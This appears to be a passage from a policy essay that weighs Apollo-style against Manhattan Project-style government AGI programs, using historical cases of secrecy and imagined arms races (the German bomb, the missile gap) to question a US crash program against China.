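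Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, conclude that a government should copy Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They think AGI would be a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a wonder weapon, so the country that uses it most widely would gain the most. They want public funding for uses in health care and education, research into alternatives to today's methods, safety work, data and new power plants. They argue that secrecy would damage public trust, and cite nuclear power as a warning. Fear of radiation and the association with the bomb slowed the growth of nuclear power, although they count only 11 deaths from it in the United States in 70 years.

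The argument about trust is persuasive, but Apollo is an odd model for Chessen and Martell's plan. Apollo had one goal, to land people on the Moon and bring them back by the end of the 1960s, and anyone could see whether it succeeded. Their program has at least half a dozen goals, which makes it look more like the Genesis Mission. Apollo also began as a race against the Soviet Union, and many Americans at the time thought it was extravagant propaganda, as Wellerstein notes.

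Secrecy also caused problems inside the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt's advisers hid the project from nearly all of Congress, so few people could question it as its cost grew from an expected $400 million to about $2 billion. Fewer than a dozen people considered how to use the bomb. The secrecy didn't keep out Soviet spies. A secret AI project would be open to the same problems, and its budget would be much harder to hide.

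### Races that turned out to be imaginary

The Manhattan Project began because of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But in the summer of 1942, as the US Army was taking over the American program, Germany's leaders decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and kept only a small research effort. The American project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and its purpose shifted from deterring a German bomb to using an American one against Japan.

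A similar mistake followed in the late 1950s. After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the United States hurried to build its own. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that this "missile gap" did not exist. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, later wrote that the Soviet Union then had four such missiles and the United States about 40.

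Some people concerned about AI risk conclude that a government should confirm it is in a race before starting a crash program. Otherwise it may speed up a dangerous technology and push its rival to respond for no benefit. The 1962 alarm over Soviet cybernetics supports this view, though officials realized the alarm was mistaken before it led to a large program.

These cases cannot show how often such fears are wrong, because people who warn against racing choose examples that suit them. Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected. Roosevelt's advisers could not have known in 1941 what Germany would decide the next year, and waiting for certainty might have been riskier than acting without it.

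The present case is also easier to check than either of those, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and Americans can download them and test how far behind they are. The competition between companies is real, but outsiders cannot so easily see whether Beijing has a secret state project to reach AGI first. The public evidence suggests that it prefers to steer private developers, which have too few advanced chips. A US crash program to beat a Chinese one could therefore repeat the mistake of 1942 and give Beijing a reason to start the project Washington feared.
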